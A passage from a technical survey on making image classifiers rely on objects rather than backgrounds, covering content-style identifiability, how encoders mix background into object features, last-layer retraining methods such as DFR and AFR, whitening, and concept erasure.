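In this two-dimensional example, no number of ordinary training images can determine the object-only rule alone, but adding one matched pair is enough. The pair shows the same waterbird once on water and once on land, and needs no label. The representations are (√2, 0) and (0, √2), so a rule that gives both the same score must have w₁ = w₂. This is the object-only rule up to a constant factor, which the ordinary labelled images determine.

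von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a general version. They call whatever the two images of a pair share *content* and whatever may change *style*. Their most practical theorem concerns an encoder g that minimises

E‖g(x) − g(x′)‖² − H(g(x))

where x and x′ are the two images of a pair and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out the outputs are. The first term penalises any output that differs between the two images, so it removes style. The second term prevents the encoder from giving every image the same output, and spreading the outputs as widely as possible requires all of the content. At the minimum, g(x) contains all the content and no style. Contrastive training, which pulls the two views of an image together and pushes different images apart, approximates this objective when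 it uses many images.

The proof needs several conditions. Content and style must determine the image through a smooth, invertible function, so the background must not hide the object. The encoder's output must have as many dimensions as there are content variables. Each style variable must have some chance of changing within a pair. Every combination of content and style must be possible. This condition fails if o = b in every image. Style may depend on content, as a water background depends on the presence of a waterbird, as long as the dependence isn't complete. Composites that put every object on every kind of background would restore the missing combinations.

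Under the theorem, the representation isolates whatever the two images in a pair share, whether or not that is the object. Von Kügelgen and colleagues showed that the shared content and the object can differ, using rendered pictures of seven kinds of object with a controlled background hue. They made pairs with the standard augmentations from contrastive training, then tested what they could predict from the representation, where a score of 1 means perfect prediction.

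| How the two views differ | Object class | Background hue |
|---|---|---|
| Large random crops | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| Small random crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Large crops and altered colours | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Small crops and altered colours | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With crops alone, the encoder kept the background and lost most of the object. If the class score is an accuracy, 0.14 is what random guessing among seven classes would give. Two crops of one picture always share the background's hue, but they may show different pieces of the object. Altering the colours solved the problem here only because hue was the background's only property. Two crops of a gull over the sea will usually both contain waves, which remain recognisable when their colours change. Contrastive training on ordinary photographs can therefore be expected to preserve the type of scene.

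In a simulation from the same paper, when style was independent of content, the learned representation predicted content almost perfectly (R² of 1.00) and style hardly at all (0.07). When style depended on content, R² was still 0.99 for content but rose to 0.80 for style, probably because content itself now predicted style. Similarly, an encoder that kept only the bird would still let a probe identify the background of 95% of Waterbirds training images. A probe for leftover background information therefore needs test images in which object and background are unrelated.

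A later review, *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026), makes the limits more precise by distinguishing pairs that researchers design from pairs found in the data. Researchers can ensure that the conditions hold for pairs they design, but for found pairs, such as photographs and their captions, the conditions are hypotheses that need a separate argument in every case. *SmartCLIP* (2025) proves a result for captions by estimating which latent variables each caption covers. But a caption such as "a gull over the sea" covers the background as well as the object, so the image and caption share both.

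*Variance Fingerprints* (2026) distinguishes identifying the content as a block from identifying its individual coordinates. An object-only rule needs only the block, because any function of a block that contains no background is also free of background. However, the theory determines the block only up to an invertible function, which may be nonlinear, so a linear head isn't guaranteed to be enough.

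Pairs may not be necessary if the images come from several sources with different styles. Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) prove in *Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* that one can then recover content by matching the distribution of images from each source, provided that the styles vary enough between sources and the content has the same distribution in all of them. The Waterbirds dataset, sorted by background, falls far short of the last condition because waterbirds make up 1.6% of the training images on land and 85% of those on water.

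To recover the style as well, Timilsina and colleagues assume that a small change of content and a small change of style move the image in orthogonal directions. Orthogonality also helps explain why masks work. Recolouring a gull and recolouring the lake behind it change different pixels, so the two changes are orthogonal in pixel space, but they aren't necessarily orthogonal after an encoder has processed the image.

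### How encoders spread information across the image

Encoders keep a rough map of the image until almost the last step. ResNet-50 turns a 224-by-224 image into a 7-by-7 grid of cells, each with 2,048 numbers, and a vision transformer has a vector for each patch. Three operations mix the cells, so each one describes more than its own part of the image. Using the mask to keep only the cells on the object therefore doesn't remove all information about the background.

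Convolution is the most local of the operations that mix information between cells. A 3-by-3 convolution combines each cell with its eight neighbours. Late in the network, a cell corresponds to a 32-pixel square, so one convolution can bring in information from 32 pixels further away. The region that can influence a cell, its *receptive field*, becomes much larger than the cell's own square.

In a transformer, *attention* lets distant patches influence one another in a single step. It adds to each patch vector hᵢ a weighted average over all the patches,

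hᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ V hⱼ

where the matrix V transforms each vector and the weights aᵢⱼ depend on the image. Information about a gull can reach every patch of sky in one layer.

Finally, *global average pooling* replaces the grid with its mean. With a linear head, the image's score is the average of the scores the head would give each cell. Suppose a distant gull covers 4 of the 49 cells, and each of those cells scores +6, while the 45 forest cells score −1 each. The average is (24 − 45)/49 = −0.43, so the classifier predicts "landbird". A mask applied after pooling cannot recover the gull's 4 cells, because only the average remains.

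*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* uses this equality to examine five ImageNet classifiers by applying each one's head to every cell before pooling. The study then masks either the object's bounding box or everything outside it. The first two columns below give the share of images in which at least one background cell predicts the object's class, and the last two give the share of object cells that predict it.

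| Network | Background cells, object visible | Background cells, object covered | Object cells, background visible | Object cells, background covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 28.7% | 33.7% | 33.5% |
| EfficientNet | 55.3% | 24.6% | 44.0% | 42.2% |
| ConvNeXt | 55.2% | 34.7% | 58.3% | 57.0% |
| Swin | 89.2% | 35.8% | 75.2% | 76.0% |
| MaxViT | 90.3% | 37.9% | 77.3% | 77.1% |

Covering the object causes by far the largest drop in Swin and MaxViT, which use attention, so discarding their background cells would also discard information about the object. The drop is much smaller in ResNet-50, as expected for a network without attention.

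Covering the background changes the object cells by less than two points in every network. This is only weak evidence in favour of masking the grid, because the backgrounds were mostly typical of the labelled class and so were unlikely to push an object cell towards a wrong class. Background information can also be present in a cell without changing its top prediction.

Covering the object can itself change a cell's prediction. For some classes, ResNet-50's background cells predicted the object's class more often after the object was covered. The share of images with such predictions rose from 33.3% to 71.8% for the jacamar, a tropical bird, and from 33.3% to 66.7% for the garden spider. One explanation is that the habitat suggests the animal, but seeing the animal suppresses this effect. *Rethinking Global Average Pooling* tested this on one photograph of a garden spider. With the spider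 visible, the cells on the web predicted "spider web", but some switched to "garden spider" when a solid patch covered the spider. When a generative model removed the spider and filled in the web, the cells predicted "spider web" again. Placing the same patch on this spider-free picture made some of them switch once more, whatever the patch's colour.

In this photograph, the cause seems to be the patch, not the web. Nobody yet knows why the patch produces that particular class, and one photograph can't show how common the effect is. But it means some of the change in any covering experiment may come from the cover.

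Several studies suggest that masking the grid of patch vectors is a poor substitute for masking the image. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) compares two ways of representing one part of an object, such as a bird's wing. Late masking processes the whole image and then averages the patch vectors on the part. Early masking blocks attention between parts in every layer, which stops information from passing between them. Early masking produced representations that were consistently and substantially more specific to the part, on both birds and faces. The experiment tested parts of one object, but attention can also carry information from the background to an object, such as from a lake to a bird.

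Some patch vectors stop representing their own part of the image. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (2026) finds that in DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, these vectors become unusually long and take up information about the whole image, starting at layer 18 of the large model. Earlier work had found this in background patches and added extra vectors, called *registers*, to hold the global information instead.

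### How far object and background add up

Mixing would do little harm if the representation of a scene were the sum of an object vector and a background vector, since one could then estimate the background vector and subtract it. Zaazou and Thomas tested this with 300,000 composites of random objects on random scenes. They encoded the object alone (vₐ), the background alone (v_b) and the composite (v_ab), scaled each vector to length 1, and computed the cosine of the angle between the composite and the sum:

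S = cos(v_ab, vₐ + v_b)

A score of 1 means the composite points in exactly the same direction as the sum. These are averages for encoders of the same size, ViT-B/16.

| Encoder | Additivity score S |
|---|---|
| SigLIP 2 | 0.91 |
| CLIP | 0.82 |
| Trained on ImageNet-21K labels | 0.75 |
| MAE (trained without labels) | 0.73 |
| Trained on ImageNet-1K labels | 0.72 |
| DINOv2 | 0.66 |

The vision-language models come out clearly ahead, and Zaazou and Thomas base a training method on this, background-invariant anchor pre-training. But the scores look more impressive than they are, because zero is the wrong baseline. As the paper notes, natural images occupy only a narrow cone of the space, so even unrelated images have similar vectors. If the cosine between any two of the three vectors is c, then

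S = 2c/√(2 + 2c)

Three unrelated images would score 0.76 if each pair had a cosine of c = 0.7, and 0.84 if c = 0.8. This baseline can matter a lot in the paper's text results. In the larger SigLIP 2 text encoder, the object word and the background word alone have a cosine of 0.75, which gives a baseline of 0.80, and the two words together score 0.85. For the CLIP text encoder of the ViT-B/16 model, the baseline is 0.68 and the score is 0.90, which is much stronger evidence of additivity. For images, the best baseline would be the score after pairing each composite with the wrong object and background. Part of SigLIP 2's lead over DINOv2 could be due to its embeddings lying in a narrower cone.

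A cosine of 0.91 also leaves a large remainder. The part of the composite's vector perpendicular to the sum has length √(1 − 0.91²) = 0.41, compared with 1 for the whole vector. For CLIP, this length is 0.57. A remainder of that size could easily contain the differences between two species of bird.

Even perfect additivity wouldn't produce an object-only rule. The mixed coordinates from the start of this section are perfectly additive, since z is o times one fixed vector plus b times another, orthogonal vector. Training on them under complete correlation still gives object and background equal weight. Results from real encoders are consistent with this. Linear probes that Zaazou and Thomas trained on Waterbirds with complete correlation reached a worst-group accuracy of 24.5% with CLIP and 21.9% with SigLIP 2, even though SigLIP 2 has higher additivity. Additivity makes the background's contribution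 the same for every object, so it is easier to subtract once it has been identified.

How much a subtraction damages the object depends on the angle between the two contributions. Ying, Hase and Bansal (2023), in *Adaptive Contextual Perception*, measured this before the current vision-language encoders were available. They call a representation *factorised* if objects and backgrounds occupy orthogonal subspaces, meaning separate sets of directions. Their geometric measure is

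factorisation = 1 − (variance from object changes that lies in the background's subspace) / (all variance from object changes)

For example, suppose changing the object moves z along (1, 0) and changing the background moves it along (0.6, 0.8). The overlap is 0.6² = 0.36, so factorisation is 1 − 0.36 = 0.64. Deleting the background direction would also delete 36% of the variance the object produces.

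Ying and colleagues used two other measures. One is the accuracy of a single linear probe that classifies both isolated objects and isolated backgrounds. The other compares the distances between representations with an ideal pattern in which each object or background class forms its own tight cluster. They scored feature weighting separately by subtracting the change in the representation after a background swap from the change after an object swap.

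They trained 170 small networks on each of two sets of composites, one with coloured backgrounds and one with scenes. They then tried to predict each network's average accuracy on two tests: clear objects on random backgrounds and corrupted objects on their usual backgrounds. On coloured backgrounds, ordinary test accuracy and the training method together explained about half of the variation between networks (R² of 0.505). Adding the factorisation measures raised R² to 0.925. On scenes, the increase was smaller, from 0.696 to 0.838.

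Ying and colleagues found stronger evidence that factorisation matters by intervening on ten ordinarily trained networks. They rotated the object subspace towards the background subspace and left the head unchanged. On scenes, factorisation fell by 86% and accuracy on random backgrounds by 18%. Some of the accuracy loss could come from giving the head a representation it wasn't trained on. But accuracy on corrupted objects with their usual backgrounds rose by 6%, which general damage wouldn't explain. All these measures require isolated objects and backgrounds, so anyone who can compute them already has masks and could use a pixel method instead.

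Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, apply a stricter test of additivity to CLIP, SigLIP and DINO encoders. They subtract the average representation, keep only the directions that linear probes use, and rescale them so that a few large directions can't dominate. A sum of one vector per concept then explains part of the remaining variation, with an R² of 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. The representations are therefore partly additive. The test covers several concepts at once, such as shape, size, colour and position, so the figure for object and background alone could be higher or lower.

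Changes to different concepts were also nearly orthogonal, with an average cosine of about 0.1, compared with 0.32 in an untrained encoder. Encoders with a higher R² did better on combinations of concepts that their probes had not seen in training.

Uselis and colleagues also prove that, for concepts with two values each, a linear head trained in the ordinary way classifies every combination correctly, and makes the same predictions whichever permitted training set it learns from, if and only if the representation is additive and the concepts are orthogonal. With only two concepts, such as bird type and background, both versions of the theorem require a permitted training set to contain three of the four groups. If bird type and background are completely correlated, the training data contain only two groups, so even an ideal representation needs examples from at least one minority group for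 ordinary training of the head to yield an object-only rule.

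## Refitting the last layer on a fixed representation

If at least a few minority-group images are available, the way to use them that takes the least compute is to keep the encoder fixed and fit a new head. For ResNet-50 and two classes, this means fitting 2,048 weights and a constant instead of retraining more than 20 million weights. Each image passes through the encoder only once, and fitting the head then takes seconds or minutes. This method works only if the representation already contains information about the object in a form that a linear head can use.

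### Deep feature reweighting

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) introduced the standard method of this kind, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR). On Waterbirds, it works as follows.

1. Train a network on the whole training set in the ordinary way, without group labels. Freeze the encoder and discard the head.
2. Take images that the network has not seen in training, each with a group label. Kirichenko and colleagues use the validation set.
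3. Balance the groups by keeping every image of the smallest group and drawing the same number at random from each of the others. The smallest validation groups have 133 images, so a balanced subset has 532.
4. Compute z for these images and fit a logistic regression (a linear head trained on cross-entropy) with an ℓ1 penalty, which adds a multiple of Σ|wₖ| to the loss. The penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, which helps when there are 2,048 weights and only 532 images.
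5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 ten times with new random subsets, and average the ten heads.

The only setting to tune is the penalty strength. Kirichenko and colleagues split the validation set to choose it, then refit on the whole set.

In a balanced subset, half of the birds over water are waterbirds, so the background alone does not predict the label. In the previous section's example of mixed coordinates, z₂ = (o − b)/√2 was always zero in training. With four groups of equal size, z₂ varies as much as z₁, so training can find the equal weights on z₁ and z₂ that cancel the background.

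DFR raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 74.9% to 92.9%. Average accuracy, weighted by the training proportions, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, as expected when a rule stops using a background that usually matches the label. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. Group DRO, which trains the whole network and needs a group label for every training image, reached worst-group accuracies of 91.4% on Waterbirds and 88.9% on CelebA.

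The refit should use images that the encoder wasn't trained on. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reusing the encoder's own training images worked clearly worse, probably because the network had memorised the minority-group images among them. This isn't a problem for a general-purpose encoder that wasn't trained on the dataset. *$A^2$* (2026) applies DFR to such an encoder, DINOv2. For datasets without a validation set, it sets aside 20% of the training images for tuning and fits the head on balanced subsets of the rest. It also averages 20 heads instead of ten.

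### What the encoder had already learned

The idea for DFR came from an experiment on what the encoder learns when its head relies on the background. Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on versions of Waterbirds in which the correlation between bird type and background varied. They tested each network on the usual test images and on images of the same kinds of birds against a plain grey background.

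| Training images | Worst group, usual backgrounds | Worst group, grey background |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of backgrounds match the bird | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% match | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% match | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

The network trained under complete correlation did almost as well on grey backgrounds as a network trained without scenery. Accuracy on a neutral background is good evidence that the encoder represents the object, because only the bird distinguishes the classes there, but it is weak evidence of an object-only rule. In 2022 this result contradicted a common view that poor worst-group accuracy came from poor representations. However, all four networks started from ImageNet weights, and ImageNet has many bird classes, so the encoders probably had many useful bird features before they were trained on Waterbirds.

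Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from scratch on images made of two pictures, one above the other. The top half was a handwritten 0 or 1, and the bottom half was another digit, a piece of clothing or a vehicle. When both halves perfectly predicted the label in training, the networks used only the top digit and had a worst-group accuracy of zero. A linear head fitted on balanced images could still classify the bottom half accurately if it was a digit or clothing, but not if it was a car or truck. When the top digit matched the label in only 99% of training images, the linear head could classify the vehicles too.

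These results qualify Shah and colleagues' finding that networks did not use the vehicles to classify images. An encoder may represent an object that the last layer does not use, but under complete correlation the encoder may also fail to learn a difficult object well. Even when the encoder had learned the object under complete correlation, recovering it required balanced images.

Composites can supply those images. On ImageNet-9, Kirichenko and colleagues froze a ResNet-50 and fitted a head on ordinary photographs. The head reached 92% accuracy on objects against black backgrounds and 86% on objects against random backgrounds. Refitting it on random-background composites improved both figures, as well as accuracy on objects pasted onto paintings, which were not in the refitting data. When they added an equal number of ordinary photographs to that data, the head kept most of its accuracy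 on ordinary images. This version needs object masks but no group labels.

### Automatic feature reweighting

Labeling enough minority-group images for DFR can take a lot of work. Finding 50 waterbirds on land in a random sample of the Waterbirds training set, for instance, would mean checking about 4,300 images. Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues (2023), in *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting*, use the network's errors instead of group labels. Their method, *automatic feature reweighting* (AFR), trains a network on 80% of the training set and refits the head on the remaining 20%, which is as unbalanced as the rest.

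For each held-out image i, let pᵢ be the probability that the trained network assigns to the correct label. A waterbird on land tends to have a low pᵢ, because the network relies on the background. The weight of the image in the refit is

μᵢ ∝ exp(−γ pᵢ) / n(yᵢ)

where n(yᵢ) is the number of held-out images with the same label and γ sets how strongly the refit favours difficult images. With γ = 4.4, an image with pᵢ = 0.2 counts about 31 times as much as one of the same class with pᵢ = 0.98, since exp(4.4 × 0.78) ≈ 31. The new head minimises the weighted loss plus a penalty on its distance from the old head,

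Σ μᵢ · lossᵢ + λ‖w − w_old‖²

At γ = 4.4, the two minority groups in Waterbirds get 46% of the total weight, although they make up only 5% of the images. A fifth of the training set contains about 48 minority-group images, so nearly half of the weight falls on these few images. The distance penalty keeps the head from overfitting to them.

AFR reached 90.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, compared with 86.7% for Just Train Twice, which trains a second network on the first one's errors. AFR added only 6% to the training time on average. Every value of γ from 0 to 30 improved on ordinary training, and the improvement was noticeable even at γ = 0, which only balances the classes.

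AFR still uses group labels to choose γ and λ, but it needs very few. With five labelled validation images, Qiu and colleagues got almost the full improvement on Waterbirds, while DFR fitted on the same five did worse than ordinary training. DFR can do better than AFR when there are many labels, because it uses them to fit the head directly.

The method depends on the network's errors identifying the groups well, which they don't always do. On CelebA, AFR reached 82.0%, well below DFR's 88.3%. The group with the second-lowest accuracy is 14 times as large as the worst group, so any γ that gives the worst group enough weight gives the larger one far too much. Qiu and colleagues also trained a small network to find the best weights from the predictions and labels, but those weights didn't balance the groups either. With weights based on the true groups, the same refit reached 86%.

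### Why refitting the head works

Earlier work reported that refitting the head improves worst-group accuracy even when the held-out images are as unbalanced as the training images. This is puzzling because the new head should learn the same correlation as the old one. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why this happens in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* and rejected their initial hypothesis.

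They had expected the cause to be *neural collapse*, in which long training pulls the representations of all training images of a class towards one point. The majority groups would largely determine that point, so the original head would be biased. Held-out images would stay spread out, and a head fitted on them would approach a max-margin rule that might be more robust. But the measure of collapse did not approach zero even after three times the usual training, and it was similar on training and held-out images. The refitted head was still far from the max-margin rule after ten times the usual number of steps. On Waterbirds, the smallest margin in a group correlated at only 0.27 to 0.29 with the group's test accuracy.

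Group balance explained the results much better. Hill and colleagues varied the ratio of minority-group to majority-group size from 0.05 to 1, separately for the training and held-out sets, while keeping the number of images fixed. Refitting helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it hurt when the held-out set was less balanced. A refitted head's worst-group accuracy was close to that of a whole network trained with the same balance, and on Waterbirds the correlation between the two was above 0.9. Results were similar with Swin, a transformer.

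This also explains the earlier reports of improvement without balanced groups. On Waterbirds, the earlier work refitted the head on half of the official validation set, whose backgrounds are balanced. On two other datasets, it compared the refit with networks weakened by a poor method of balancing classes. When Hill and colleagues held out part of the Waterbirds training set and didn't balance the classes, refitting gave no clear improvement. AFR fits this explanation because its weights make the held-out set more balanced without identifying the groups.

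On CelebA, balancing the groups by discarding majority-group images consistently gave DFR better worst-group accuracy than repeating minority-group images or giving them more weight. This agrees with what Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found when training whole networks.

Hill and colleagues do not explain why ordinary training teaches the encoder about the object. Without an explanation, nobody can predict whether a given encoder will be good enough for refitting the last layer.

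### When refitting is not enough

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign lesions had a coloured patch next to them, while none of the malignant ones did. They pasted patches onto some malignant images in the validation and test sets to create the missing group.

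| Group | Ordinary training | After DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report that worst-group accuracy rose from 64.4% to 85.8%, but they define the worst group as the one with the lowest accuracy before the refit. After the refit, the lowest accuracy is 77.7%, for benign lesions without a patch. The average over the two groups without patches rose by only 2.4 points, so most of the improvement on malignant lesions seems to come from predicting "malignant" more often, which balancing the classes would also achieve.

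The high accuracy on images with patches is also suspicious. All the patches in malignant images were pasted in, while those in benign images were real, so the refitted head may have learned to tell pasted patches from real ones. Composites carry the same risk when only one class is edited.

Le and colleagues also looked at individual entries of z and found that DFR gave zero weight to 96% of them on the skin images and 65% on Waterbirds. Some of the entries it dropped responded only to the patch, but some it kept responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one.

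This is a plausible way for a refit to fail, but the evidence is limited to a few heatmaps, and a mixed entry isn't necessarily harmful. A head can combine mixed entries such as z₁ and z₂ so that the background cancels, if each entry is the sum of an object contribution and a background contribution. If an entry instead switches from the lesion to the patch whenever a patch is present, it carries no information about the lesion in those images, and no weight on that entry can restore it.

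The encoder's training also affects the result. *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage* (2026) used the Group DRO loss to fit only the head of an ordinarily trained ResNet-50 and reached 65.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds. The published figure for training the whole network with this loss is 91.4%. The paper notes that its encoder was trained in a deliberately simple way and that it used a different evaluation set, so freezing the encoder may explain only part of the difference.

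### Whitening the representation

DFR and AFR change how much each image counts in the fit. *Whitening* instead rescales the representation, which counteracts the tendency to rely on large features that we saw in the two-feature example. It needs no group labels.

Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, start from the *covariance matrix* of the training representations, which records how much each entry of z varies and how the entries vary together. Its eigenvectors are a set of perpendicular directions along which the data are uncorrelated, and its eigenvalue λₖ is the variance along direction k. If wₖ is the head's weight along that direction, let

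vₖ = wₖ√λₖ

so that |vₖ| is the standard deviation of the direction's contribution to the score. The max-margin rule minimises ‖w‖², which in these terms is

‖w‖² = Σ vₖ²/λₖ

For the same contribution to the score, a direction with variance 25 is penalized 1/25 as much as a direction with variance 1. If the scenery varies more than the birds, a rule that uses the scenery has a smaller norm than one that uses the birds. An ordinary ℓ2 penalty, which adds a multiple of ‖w‖² to the loss, also favors the scenery rule in this case.

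Whitening divides the component along each direction by its standard deviation, so every λₖ becomes 1 and the penalty becomes Σ vₖ².

1. Compute z for the training images and subtract the mean.
2. Estimate the covariance matrix, and find its eigenvectors and eigenvalues.
3. Express each z in the eigenvector directions and divide each coordinate by √λₖ.
4. Fit a linear head with an ℓ2 penalty on the result. Apply the same transformation, with the same mean and eigenvalues, to every new image.

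The eigenvalues estimated in step 2 are unreliable when z has nearly as many entries as there are images. The smallest estimates are then far too small, and dividing by their square roots turns faint noise into large features. Holstege and colleagues use a *shrinkage* estimator, which keeps the eigenvectors and corrects each eigenvalue separately. In their simulation, whitening without shrinkage performed poorly when there were as many noise entries as images. On Waterbirds, with 4,795 training images and 2,048 entries, shrinkage helped slightly on average, but the difference was not statistically significant.

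Standardising each entry of z to variance 1 does not replace whitening, because the entries remain correlated. On Waterbirds, whitening gave a worst-group accuracy 13.5 points higher than no preprocessing and 23.6 points higher than standardising, so standardising was about 10 points worse than no preprocessing. Holstege and colleagues fine-tuned the ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, balanced the classes when fitting the head, and chose the penalty by class-balanced accuracy, so they used no group labels, even for tuning.

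Whitening also improved DFR and AFR on Waterbirds. However, Holstege and colleagues used a version of the validation set that keeps the training correlation and has only 13 waterbirds on land. A balanced subset of it has 52 images, compared with 532 for the official validation set, so whitening might help less with the official set. On CelebA, whitening improved the plain probe but made no significant difference to DFR or AFR.

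The method assumes that the high-variance directions are the misleading ones. In close-up photographs, the object may vary more than the background, and whitening would then remove a useful preference. On a language task where negation words were the spurious feature, whitening made no significant difference to the plain probe.

### What whitening can and cannot identify

Holstege and colleagues derive the weights that the whitened rule gives to the object and the background in a simple model. The object feature is the label, +1 or −1, plus random noise with standard deviation σ. The background feature is the background type, also +1 or −1, plus noise with the same standard deviation, and the sum is multiplied by a scale factor. The representation also has many entries that contain only noise. If the background type matches the label in a share κ of the training images, the correlation between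 the two is ρ = 2κ − 1.

With more noise entries than images and both numbers growing, Theorem 1 gives the limits of the weights. Multiplying each weight by the scale of its feature gives the average contribution to the score:

object = (1 + σ² − ρ²) / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

background = ρσ² / ((1 + σ²)² − ρ²)

The scale factor has dropped out, so making the background feature larger no longer increases its influence. For σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.8 (90% of backgrounds match), the object contributes 0.37/0.3801 ≈ 0.97 and the background 0.008/0.3801 ≈ 0.02. The next table applies the same formulas to stronger correlations.

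| Matching backgrounds | ρ | Object | Background | Margin with a mismatched background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| 95% | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.91 |
| 99% | 0.98 | 0.83 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 99.9% | 0.998 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Approaching 100% | → 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

The margins leave out the noise entries, which make individual scores vary. As the correlation approaches 1, object and background contribute equally, and the whitened rule can no longer classify a waterbird on land. In the mixed-coordinates example, whitening enlarges z₂ until it counts as much as z₁, but under complete correlation z₂ has no variation to enlarge.

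The even split at ρ = 1 also depends on the two features being equally noisy. Repeating the calculation with different noise levels gives each feature a contribution inversely proportional to its noise variance. If the object feature's noise variance is four times the background feature's, the background contributes four times as much as the object. This could easily happen with a small or partly hidden bird next to an obvious lake.

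### Complete correlation with current encoders

A better encoder doesn't solve this problem. Zaazou and Thomas fitted heads on frozen CLIP and SigLIP 2 encoders, using Waterbirds and a second dataset. The second dataset labels people by gender and shows them against stereotyped backgrounds, such as a kitchen or a construction site. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Encoder and dataset | Plain probe, 95% correlation | DFR, 95% correlation | Plain probe, 100% correlation |
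|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, Waterbirds | 61.6% | 91.3% | 24.5% |
| SigLIP 2, Waterbirds | 67.4% | 92.2% | 21.9% |
| CLIP, gender | 23.4% | 66.8% | 5.3% |
| SigLIP 2, gender | 32.3% | 71.4% | 9.3% |

At 95% correlation on Waterbirds, DFR raises CLIP's worst-group accuracy by almost 30 points without changing the encoder, so the representation contains enough information about the birds. AFR does nearly as well, at 89.1%. At 100% correlation, the plain probe scores far below the 50% expected from guessing, because it predicts from the background even when the bird conflicts with it.

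Zaazou and Thomas report no DFR or AFR results at 100% correlation, because there are no minority-group images to use. Balancing the two remaining groups only balances the classes. AFR would give more weight to difficult images, but those images would all have matching backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer ran DFR at 100% correlation, and it did worse than ordinary training.

When Zaazou and Thomas fine-tuned all of CLIP after fitting the head, worst-group accuracy was 72.6% at 95% correlation but only 23.8% at 100%, so freezing the encoder isn't the cause of the failure. Their remedy, anchor pre-training, trains the encoder on composites before introducing the skewed dataset.

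### Which variant suits which labels

| Available besides class labels | Suitable method | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, but some images break the correlation | Whitening, with balanced classes | The object may be the high-variance feature |
| A handful of group labels | AFR, using the labels only for tuning | Errors may not identify the worst group |
| Dozens or more labelled images from every group | DFR, with or without whitening | The encoder may represent the object poorly |
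| Masks, with or without minority-group images | DFR on composites | The head may learn traces of pasting |
| No masks and no minority-group images | None of these methods | The background can fully determine the rule |

The number of group labels at which DFR becomes a better choice than AFR depends on the encoder and on how hard the object is to recognise. On Waterbirds, five group labels were far too few for DFR and 133 per group were plenty. Fitting a head takes little compute, so it makes sense to try both methods and compare them on labelled images that neither has used.

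Whitening also takes little enough computation to try whenever some images break the correlation. Without group labels, however, ordinary validation accuracy isn't enough to tell whether whitening has helped, and it may even fall when the rule stops using the background. A paired swap with a few dozen cut-out objects would give a first indication and requires masks only for those objects.

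## Deleting background directions and features from the representation

Refitting the head leaves the background in the representation and depends on balanced images to keep the head from using it. Another approach is to delete the background from z before fitting the head. Most of these methods estimate which directions or features of z encode the background, remove them, refit the head on what is left, and test the result. Removing them is simple algebra, but estimating them is hard because the estimate often comes from the same skewed images that caused the classifier to rely on the background.

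### Removing one direction

Let v be a vector of length 1 that points the way z moves when the background changes. The projection

z′ = z − (z·v)v

subtracts the part of z that lies along v. Take the overlapping directions used earlier to explain factorisation, where the object moves z along (1, 0) and the background moves it along v = (0.6, 0.8). With o and b equal to +1 or −1 as before, z = o(1, 0) + b(0.6, 0.8).

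| Image | z | z·v | z′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1.6, 0.8) | 1.6 | (0.64, −0.48) |
| Waterbird on land | (0.4, −0.8) | −0.4 | (0.64, −0.48) |

The two pictures of the waterbird now have the same representation, so any head fitted to z′ is object-only. The object's contribution has also shrunk from length 1 to √(0.64² + 0.48²) = 0.8, because part of it lay along v. Larger weights make up for the loss in this noise-free example, but in a real encoder, noise in other directions does not shrink with the object's contribution, so similar objects become harder to tell apart.

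Deleting v creates no new linear rules. Since w·z′ = (w − (w·v)v)·z, a linear head on z′ is equivalent to a head on z whose weights are perpendicular to v. Deletion helps only by ruling out heads with a component along v that training would otherwise produce.

The result depends on which vector one deletes. A linear probe that recovers b from this representation without interference from o has weights (0, 1.25), which point in a different direction from v. Deleting the probe's direction leaves the entry o + 0.6b, which still contains the background.

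### Estimating the background from labels

*Iterative null-space projection* (INLP) deletes probe directions repeatedly, to remove background information that a single deletion leaves behind. It fits a linear classifier to predict the background, projects out that classifier's weights, and repeats both steps on what remains until no linear classifier can predict the background. In the example, the entry o + 0.6b still predicts the background correctly 75% of the time after the first round, so a second round deletes it, which also removes the information about the bird.

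LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) avoids this by using averages. Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues prove in *LEACE* (2023) that no linear classifier can predict the background better than a constant guess if and only if the average representation is the same for every background type. This is equivalent to zero covariance between the background label and each entry of z. Many transformations achieve this, and LEACE is the one that changes z least in mean squared distance. For two background types, it is

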